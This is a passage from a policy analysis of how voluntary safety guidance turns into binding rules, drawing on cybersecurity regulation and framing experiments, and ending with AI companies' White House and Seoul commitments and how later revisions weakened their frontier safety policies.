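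The case suggests that a promise to follow the framework is a poor basis for a deception claim, because nearly any company that has compared itself with the document can truthfully say it uses the framework. To hold firms to their voluntary promises, a regulator needs promises that can be checked, such as "we enforce complex passwords." This kind of enforcement may also discourage candor. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports fears in the industry that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments, so that security staff would stop writing problems down. That would undermine the self-assessment the framework relies on.

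### "Reasonable" security at the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against a company that has made no promises about security, because its authority covers "unfair" practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Since the early 2000s, the FTC has used both powers against companies whose security it considers unreasonable.

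The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel chain Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2015 and let the case continue. Wyndham then settled, and the order allowed it to show compliance largely through annual audits based on the payment card industry's private security standard.

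In 2016 FTC staff considered whether following the NIST framework would satisfy the agency. They said companies could not "comply" with the framework because it isn't a checklist, though its approach was consistent with the FTC's own. Companies can therefore use it to organise their security and explain their decisions, but the FTC offers nothing like Ohio's defence.

In 2018 an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what LabMD had to do, which left no clear way to enforce it. The FTC has since written more detailed orders. In 2025 it required the web-hosting company GoDaddy to adopt specific measures, including multi-factor authentication (requiring something besides a password to log in), and to have an outside assessor review its security programme every two years. The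 FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order.

### Pipelines: ten years of guidelines, then three weeks

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. In 2001 Congress gave it authority over all forms of transport, including the power to issue emergency security directives without first inviting public comment. For pipelines, it chose voluntary guidelines, which it published in 2011 and revised in 2018 to reflect the NIST framework.

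In December 2018, GAO reported that the TSA's pipeline security branch had fallen from the equivalent of 14 full-time staff in fiscal years 2012 and 2013 to one in 2014. GAO also found that the guidelines recommended stronger protection for "critical" facilities without clearly defining the term, and that operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems reported having no critical facilities. An operator could therefore avoid the most demanding advice by classifying its own facilities as non-critical.

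On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found that criminals had locked some of its computers and were demanding a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the East Coast, for five days. Drivers queued for petrol and many stations ran out. Colonial paid about $4.4 million. The attackers had logged in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial had put off a voluntary cybersecurity review offered by the TSA. A rule requiring a second login factor on remote accounts would have closed that route, though the attackers might have found another.

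The TSA issued its first binding directive within three weeks. Operators of the most important pipelines had to report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours and appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any time. They also had 30 days to compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines, which were unchanged, and report any gaps to the government. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware.

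Pipeline companies objected strongly to the second directive. They said that the TSA had consulted them too little and set deadlines they couldn't meet. They also argued that the agency had applied office computing rules, such as those on passwords and software updates, to equipment that controls pumps and valves, where a badly timed update can stop the flow of fuel. Several Republican senators asked for an official review of how the agency had written the directives.

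In July 2022 the TSA replaced most of the detailed instructions with required outcomes. Each operator had to propose its own plan for reaching them, and the plan became binding once the TSA approved it. Industry associations welcomed the change. Since the directive was just as compulsory as before, much of their earlier opposition seems to have been to its design. In November 2024 the TSA proposed a permanent rule, based partly on the NIST framework, to replace the directives, which expire unless it renews them.

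### Connected devices in Britain

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for household devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, speakers and baby monitors. Many of these devices came with the same password on every unit, and in 2016 attackers had used such passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices and knock major websites offline. The code had 13 guidelines and gave priority to three: no universal default passwords, a public way to report security flaws, and regular software updates. HP and Centrica Hive were the first companies to sign up.

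Outsiders could measure adoption of the second guideline by checking manufacturers' websites. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, published an annual count covering several hundred manufacturers worldwide. In 2018 just under 10 percent had a public way to report flaws. The share rose to 13 percent in 2019, 19 percent in 2020, 22 percent in 2021 and 27 percent in 2022. At that pace it would not have reached 90 percent until the second half of the 2030s. The voluntary code may not have caused all of even this slow rise, because the government announced in January 2020 that it intended to legislate, and some manufacturers were probably preparing for the law.

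A contact page costs very little to set up, so expense is a poor excuse for the figures. The figures also gave ministers public evidence of who was not following the guidance, which American officials lacked for the NIST framework. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security requirements came into force on 29 April 2024.

The law covers only the three priorities. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords and must publish a way to report flaws. The law weakens the priority on security updates, since manufacturers must say how long they will provide them but don't have to meet a minimum period. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The code had meanwhile become the basis of a European technical standard, and a manufacturer can satisfy the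 law by meeting the relevant parts of that standard, so companies that had followed the code early had little left to do.

### The Secure by Design pledge

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried a similar approach with business software, but no law followed. In April 2023 it began a campaign called Secure by Design to persuade software makers to take more responsibility for security instead of leaving it to their customers. In May 2024 CISA announced that 68 companies had signed a pledge.

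Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to make a "good-faith effort" for a year to work towards seven goals. Four are to increase the use of multi-factor authentication, reduce default passwords, reduce entire classes of preventable flaws, and get more customers to install security updates. The other three are to publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, describe known flaws accurately in public databases, and give customers the records they need to detect an intrusion. Each company chooses how to measure its progress and which products to start with. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* noted that CISA would have little recourse if signers picked only the goals they liked.

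Many companies signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge. Cybersecurity Dive put the total at more than 250 in April 2025, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267. Bright Defense, which sells security services, put it at 367 in July 2026 in *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

There is much less evidence of implementation. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from ten companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare. Others, such as Okta and Sophos, have described their progress elsewhere. Sophos admitted in July 2025 that it had not fully met every goal, but the public record is likely to contain few such admissions. Under the pledge, a company that makes measurable progress should publish it, while one that doesn't is only encouraged to tell CISA, and CISA does not "enforce nor verify adherence".

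Some of the reported changes are real improvements, but the pledge may not have caused them. Snowflake, which stores data for other businesses, said it would block password-only logins by November 2025. It already had a strong reason to do so, because in 2024 criminals had used stolen passwords to break into the accounts of many of its customers. Microsoft had started its large security programme in November 2023, six months before the pledge existed. As with the EPA's 33/50 programme, companies could join and report work they were already doing, and CISA welcomed signers that already met the goals.

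CISA faced complaints about regulation even though it presented its pledge as voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the original version of the pledge contained firmer commitments, which executives resisted, and that companies worried the agency was effectively trying to regulate software security. In March 2025 BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked the new Trump administration to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", but did not name the pledge.

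By then the programme was losing the staff who persuaded companies to honour the pledge, which still exists. One of its three senior advisers, Jack Cable, left in January 2025, and the other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their departures on 21 April, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. CISA's acting director said the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described the agency that October as still recovering from major workforce cuts.

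Lord and Zabierek continued their work outside government by launching a non-profit on 9 November 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), they argue that the software industry's incentives "reward speed to market over customer safety", and that cars and aviation show an industry can change. CISA had also compared its campaign with the improvement of car safety in the 1960s. The car comparison is weak support for a voluntary pledge, since American car makers installed seat belts in every new car only after Congress passed a safety law in 1966.

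Buyers could apply some of the missing pressure. In August 2026 more than 200 companies signed a letter on defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks, again without binding targets. In *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), Rob Smith proposes that corporate customers demand figures from their suppliers on three measures from the letter: how much of a system the defences cover, how fast the supplier contains an attack, and whether its fixes work. Large customers have the leverage to do this, as the card networks showed, but a small business buying accounting software does not.

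### What made guidance binding, and how long it took

| Voluntary guidance | Published | Consequences began | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, for federal agencies | February 2014 | May 2017 | Presidential order |
| NIST framework, for Ohio businesses | February 2014 | November 2018 (a legal defence, not a duty) | State law meant to avoid mandates |
| TSA pipeline guidelines | 2011 | May 2021 | Colonial Pipeline attack |
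| UK device code | October 2018 | April 2024 | Slow adoption |
| Secure by Design pledge | May 2024 | None from the pledge itself | |

The pipeline guidelines stayed voluntary the longest but became binding the fastest after something went wrong. The TSA could act in three weeks because it had held the necessary power for twenty years. British ministers had good evidence from yearly counts but no suitable power, so they needed an act of Parliament. That law took effect more than four years after they announced it. A disaster gives officials a reason to act, but their speed depends heavily on the powers they already have.

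CISA has no general authority over software makers, and no single breach has led to a law granting it. The strongest pressure on many signers now comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which will require most software products sold in the EU to have secure default settings and their makers to handle vulnerabilities.

The federal government has also reversed some moves from voluntary guidance to binding requirements. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to buy software only from producers that attested to following NIST's guidance on secure development. In January 2026 it withdrew that policy, calling it burdensome, and let each agency decide what to ask for. The Federal Communications Commission reversed itself more quickly. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers had broken into several American telephone companies, it ruled that an existing wiretapping law required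 carriers to secure their networks. That November, under a new chairman, it voted 2 to 1 to withdraw the ruling, partly because the carriers had promised to improve their security voluntarily.

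## Experiments on wording and on whether voluntary action weakens support for law

Officials who relabel a safety measure usually change the measure too, as the sponsors of the 2012 cybersecurity bill did when they dropped its mandates. An experiment can change the label alone. The experiments that come closest to this are mostly about the environment, and most of their subjects are ordinary citizens.

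### A carbon tax or a carbon offset

In 2010 three researchers at Columbia University published a test of two names for the same charge. They asked Americans to choose between pairs of identical products, one of which cost slightly more because it included a charge for carbon emissions. One pair was a return flight between New York and Los Angeles, which cost $345 without the charge and $352 with it. The money would pay for alternative energy or for capturing carbon dioxide. Some participants were told the charge was a "carbon tax" and others that it was a "carbon offset". The table gives the share who chose the more expensive product.

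| | First experiment, "offset" | First experiment, "tax" | Second experiment, "offset" | Second experiment, "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 49% | 28% | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 53% | 13% | 58% | 26% |

The first experiment, with 245 people, changed the explanation slightly as well as the name. One version explained that the tax would make prices reflect the true cost to society, while the other explained that the offset would make an activity carbon neutral. Some people may have found the second reason more persuasive. The second experiment, with 337 people, changed only the word. The gap among Republicans narrowed from 40 points to 32, but Democrats still hardly reacted to the label.

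The researchers explained the gap with query theory, which holds that people weigh options by asking themselves one question at a time and answer the first question most fully. Someone who likes the sound of the more expensive ticket first thinks of reasons to buy it, and then thinks of fewer reasons to buy the cheaper one. Participants in the second experiment listed their thoughts before choosing. When the charge was called a tax, Republicans tended to think of the cheaper ticket's advantages earlier than Democrats did. Participants' reported mood did not depend on the label, which counts against the simpler explanation that the word "tax" just annoyed them.

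In a third experiment, researchers told 316 people which side to consider first. The gap between the parties disappeared when the required order was the opposite of the one that came naturally. But only 46 percent of the Republicans told to start with arguments for the tax did so, and those who did may have disliked the tax less to begin with.

Participants in the first experiment also rated whether the charge should be compulsory for all products of that type. "Offset" raised support for this among Independents and Republicans, but by much less than it changed their own choices. A label may therefore affect which ticket people buy more than whether they support a law. Both versions said that the charge might or might not be mandatory, so the results show a dislike of the word "tax" rather than a preference for voluntary measures. The choices were hypothetical, so no one actually paid the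 extra $7.

A more recent study, Engstrom et al. (2026), suggests that describing carbon pricing in terms meant to suit voters' own politics can fail. The matching descriptions did not raise support, and a left-green one lowered it among left-leaning voters compared with neutral wording. Right-leaning voters barely reacted, whereas in the Columbia study they were the ones who responded to the wording and the left was indifferent. One possible reason for the difference is that the Columbia researchers swapped the name of a charge, while Engstrom et al. attached a political message to a policy, which voters may recognise as an attempt to win them over.

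### Voluntary action and demand for a law

Firms sometimes regulate themselves to forestall a law, a strategy that Egorov and Harstad model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017). The strategy can work through public opinion only if voluntary action reduces public support for the law, an effect known as crowding out.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action by companies weakens support for law among voters, environmental activists and government officials. They first asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described what companies might do voluntarily, and asked again. The voluntary step was either deep (making containers from 70 percent recycled material) or shallow (30 percent), and either all or only half of the companies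 in the industry would take it.

Even modest steps reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most strongly when every company took part. In a summary of the research, Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which supporters of regulation won 68 percent of the time if companies did nothing, 16 percent if the whole industry took the shallow step, and 4 percent if it took the deep one. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing", or exaggerated claims to be helping the environment, "may be effective".

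These percentages do not mean that most people changed their minds, but in a close contest a small loss of support is enough to turn a majority into a minority. If 53 percent of voters want a ban and a tenth of them lose interest, support drops below 48 percent. The method may have enlarged the effect, because people who answer the same question twice, with new information in between, can guess that the researcher expects a different answer.

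Later evidence points to a much smaller effect. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies and the kinds of law legislators were debating. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on participants' support for a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles.

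The second experiment was about insecticides that harm bees, a subject chosen because opinions on it might be easier to move. It was also the subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out. Participants who read about Walmart's voluntary efforts became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about 3 points out of 100. Two reactions seem to have had opposite effects. People thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a law, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support.

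Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, and Malhotra and colleagues had found the strongest effect when a whole industry acted, so Kim and colleagues repeated the industry-wide test too. They found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result. Crowding out among the public is therefore probably real in some circumstances but too small to decide most political fights. The new experiments did not include officials or activists, so the earlier result for those groups has not been tested in the same way.

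### When the voluntary step looks inadequate

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested whether exposing the weakness of a voluntary programme revives demand for a law. The experiment involved 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read about real voluntary efforts, either by supermarkets to reduce plastic packaging or by car importers to sell cleaner vehicles. A third read the same claims followed by an accusation of greenwashing, laid out like a magazine article. The supermarket article argued that replacing plastic with paper let shops sell customers a clear conscience but did nothing for the environment.

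People who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a 7-point scale than the neutral group did. But their support for legislation to cut the use of disposable products or petrol and diesel cars did not change significantly. Their support for making companies report on their progress was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' claims, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

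One explanation is that many respondents already wanted a law on disposable products, which left little room for an increase. Kolcava also found that after reading about voluntary efforts, people on the left tended to support intervention less and people on the right tended to support it more, so these shifts partly cancel out in the average. Either way, an exposé of an inadequate AI safety pledge might persuade the public that the pledge is worthless but create little new pressure for legislation.

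Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities had more success restoring support for a stronger measure. In six experiments published in 2019, they paired burdensome policies with "nudges", which steer people's choices but leave them free to choose otherwise. One nudge would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Seventy percent would have introduced a carbon tax of $40 a ton when it was the only option, but only 55 percent chose it, alone or with the nudge, when both were available.

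The drop was about 8 points in two later comparisons, neither statistically significant at the usual level, and 19 points in another, where support fell from 45 to 26 percent. A nudge about retirement savings did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not make the climate nudge less popular. Participants generally thought this nudge would be at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

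Correcting that mistake removed the effect. In the last experiment, 70 percent supported the tax when they considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. When people were told that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax was 72 percent. Explaining that the tax revenue could be used to lower other taxes had a similar effect. Neither explanation significantly changed support for the nudge.

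The American and Swiss results may differ because participants received different kinds of information. The American participants learned how much one policy would achieve compared with what was needed, while the Swiss participants read an attack on companies' honesty. The Swiss companies' claims may also have reduced support so little that there was little to restore. The nudge is an imperfect stand-in for a voluntary standard because it left households free to choose but required electricity companies to offer the default.

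### Wording and AI rules

It is hard to find an experiment or poll that gives people the same AI rule under different names, such as "regulation", "safety standards", "testing" or "guardrails", and compares the answers. The closest study varies who would write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal combined three features at random:

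- the purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- the actors developing it were either "government authorities" or "technology firms"
- it would apply at either the national or the international level.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. They also preferred rules written by government to rules written by companies, but this made only about a quarter as much difference. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference overall.

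The survey called every proposal a "proposed regulation", including those that technology firms would write. It varied the substance of the proposals but not the label, so it did not test the label's effect. Still, the result suggests that most people care more about what AI rules are for than about who writes them. If so, citizens may accept a "voluntary framework" that promises safety without paying much attention to the word "voluntary".

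In this survey, political ideology had no significant effect on support for AI regulation or on the choice between government and company rules. The word "regulation" may therefore not divide people the way "tax" divided Americans in 2010. But the analysis pooled seven countries, so it could have missed a division between Democrats and Republicans.

Other surveys test the effect of wording even less directly. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) distinguishes "softer" from "stronger" AI regulation and finds that people who trust the government tend to support both, but the two differ in strength and not only in name. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research in which support depends partly on how a regulation is framed, but this doesn't show how much the name alone matters.

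An ordinary opinion poll is usually too small to reliably detect a small effect of wording. If calling a rule a "safety standard" raises support by 3 points, about the size of the difference between government and company rules, a pollster would need roughly 4,400 people for each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A poll of 1,000 people split between two wordings will reliably detect only large effects, and a difference of a few points between two such polls could easily be chance.

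### Lobbyists, legislators and companies

The experiments provide little evidence about companies, lobbyists and legislators, who usually have more influence than the public over whether a safety measure goes ahead. The nudge researchers did repeat their test on 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. Of those who considered the carbon tax first, 76 percent supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first. This result and Malhotra and colleagues' research on officials suggest that expertise doesn't prevent these effects. But the graduates and officials were answering a survey, so they didn't have to defend a bill or satisfy donors or employers.

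The experiments on taxes and offsets probably overstate how much a label would matter in a political dispute, because each participant saw only one name for the charge and nobody contradicted it. Lobbyists have time to study what a measure does and a reason to offer a different label. In 2012, for example, senators heard the bill's sponsors call its standards voluntary and the US Chamber of Commerce call them mandates.

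None of these studies measured compliance either, so they can't show whether companies that sign more readily when a measure is called a "voluntary commitment" do what they promised.

### Easier acceptance and weaker demand

The experiments show that a softer name can make a measure easier to accept, and that a mild measure can weaken demand for a stronger one. Whether the public gains overall depends on how much protection the mild measure provides and how much it reduces the chance of a law.

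Suppose that a law has a 68 percent chance of passing without any voluntary action, and that voluntary action cuts this to 16 percent, as in Malhotra's simulations of a shallow step by a whole industry. The voluntary measure would have to provide about 62 percent of the law's protection to leave the public no worse off on average. If voluntary action cut the chance only to 66 percent, which is more like what Kim and colleagues found, about 6 percent would be enough. A pledge that companies sign and ignore provides no protection, so even a small loss of support for a law would leave the public worse off.

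## AI company commitments and frontier safety policies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies made their first joint safety pledge to the US government in July 2023, when President Biden invited seven of them to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024.

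### The White House commitments

The companies made eight promises. They would test new models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, publish their models' capabilities and limits, research harms to society such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

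According to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model already released. A company could therefore sign without changing how it tested the models it was already selling. Few of the September signatories were building frontier models, so the White House changed the threshold for them to models more powerful than the company's own best.

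The White House had no bill ready, but it presented the pledge as a step toward law, not a substitute for it. In the July text, it called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House described them as a "bridge to government action" and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden could collect signatures in weeks, but a statute had to pass a divided Congress that had not agreed on what to regulate.

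In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order was supposed to build on the companies' voluntary commitments. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the commitments remained in place, at least on paper.

### Evidence that companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. It scored all 16 signatories on these questions, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before that cutoff. The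 seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent.

Companies scored highest on their promise to identify AI-generated content, averaging 92.2 percent. Half of them made no models that produce sound or images and mostly passed by default, but the other eight still averaged 83.9 percent, higher than the companies' average on any other promise. Six of those eight help run the provenance standard C2PA. A company could get full marks for attaching a label, even though most social platforms were still failing to show C2PA labels to viewers in late 2025.

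Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven got zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, and the company scores it describes fit 17 percent. The next lowest average was 34.4 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but the company may have done the work without publishing anything. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights. Some promises were also a poor fit for several signatories, which mostly use models that other companies build.

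High scores are also hard to interpret. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that many AI companies were already testing their models by simulating attacks when they promised to do so. As with the EPA's 33/50 programme, signatories could get credit for earlier work. The White House had not recorded what each company was doing before the pledge or asked for progress reports, so the scores cannot show how much the pledge changed what companies did.

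### The first safety policies and the Seoul deadline

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy. Such a policy states publicly how a developer will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

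Governments then tried to spread the practice. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks enough, a stricter promise than any in the White House commitments.

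Governments had some warning that companies might not fully keep their commitments. At the first of these summits, in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet provided the agreed access.

By the Paris deadline, six of the 16 companies had fully met the Seoul commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, ran the tracker and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). The grades are the group's opinion of the policies' quality, though anyone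 can check whether a policy exists.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that four more companies had joined by then, bringing the total to 20. As of December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed policies from 12 of them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It counted six signatories that had published none, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices such as phones. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing the deadline.

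### How a frontier safety policy works

Most of these policies are built from if-then rules. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is the best documented example.

A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic first runs quick tests of the model's biological knowledge. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous in this way, but passing doesn't prove that it is, because answering questions is different from helping a novice succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic has therefore also supported a slower trial involving real lab work.

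A model that reaches the threshold needs protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Vetted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and has tightened security to make the model's weights harder to steal. Under the original policy, if the next level's safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

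Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and they report to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board can change the policy itself after consulting the trust. Neither decision requires outside approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the leading developers' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because no independent body could object to a revision or penalize it.

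### Models that a policy restricted or delayed

The rule on weapons took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July, treating ChatGPT Agent as having reached the "High" level for biology in its own framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) confirms that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

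These safeguards restricted what users could do with the models but did not keep them off the market. Examples of delayed releases are harder to find. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's "High" threshold, and released the model in August. The framework supplied the standard for the release decision, although Altman did not say that it had caused the delay.

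Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that several competitors adopted similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in finding that its own policy worked, and fear of lawsuits or of a real attack could have led to some of the same precautions. Still, the policy named the safeguard well before any model needed it, which makes the company's account plausible.

xAI offers a less encouraging case. In February 2025 it published a draft policy with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final policy without them. It also released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its policy had led readers to expect. These details come from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI could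 reply that a draft binds nobody, but a threshold that disappears after a model passes it has no bite.

### What the policies commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 published policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an Emirati company whose policy SaferAI had helped write, was third with 24. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

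The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and AI companies, unlike airlines, have not had decades to develop their methods. But a policy that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Competitors have therefore already promised much of what a typical policy lacks.

Companies did relatively well at describing how they decide whether to release a model, but every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies use words such as "severe" without defining them, and many hedge their commitments. Meta's policy limits certain security measures to what is "commercially practicable", which lets the company decide afterwards whether it was obliged to act. SaferAI gave such language lower marks because outsiders cannot tell in advance what a company that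 "may consider" a pause will do.

These ratings cover only companies' written policies, so a cautious company with a short policy would score badly, and a company that ignores its impressive policy would score well. The ratings apply to the versions in force during 2025, and companies have since revised several of them.

### Weaker rules in later versions

A company that dislikes one of its own rules can rewrite it, which is less embarrassing than breaking it. Revisions are therefore a better guide than open violations, which are rare, to how much the policies constrain companies.

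Under the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the danger to the world, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has occurred, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

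The case for letting a company lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker holds for one company at one moment. If a criminal can already get the same help from an unprotected model, blocking the request elsewhere achieves little. Stelling and colleagues object that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. If one careless developer releases an unprotected model and OpenAI lowers its safeguards to slightly above that level, a third company with a similar clause can point to two competitors with weaker protections. Each reduction looks small to the company making it, and no company has to account for the total. OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards slow this process, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

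Google DeepMind likewise warned in February 2025 that whether it followed its framework might depend on other companies adopting similar measures. A later version lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. That version also has a vaguer threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research. The 2025 framework originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the later version refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind nonetheless said when announcing the later version that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

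*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive policy versions from seven developers, one commitment at a time, to check whether such changes are typical. About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, and if all of those count as improvements, the share falls to just under half. OpenAI's 2025 revision was more lopsided than most. It weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten.

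Companies often did not tell readers what had changed. Where a company published an account of its revision, 64 percent of the changes were missing from it or appeared only in general terms. OpenAI listed 12 changes but left out others, such as the replacement of its promise to keep enabling "external research and government access" with an optional clause on outside evaluation. Weakened commitments went unexplained more often than strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakened ones, since the people who write such summaries may be more eager to describe what is new.

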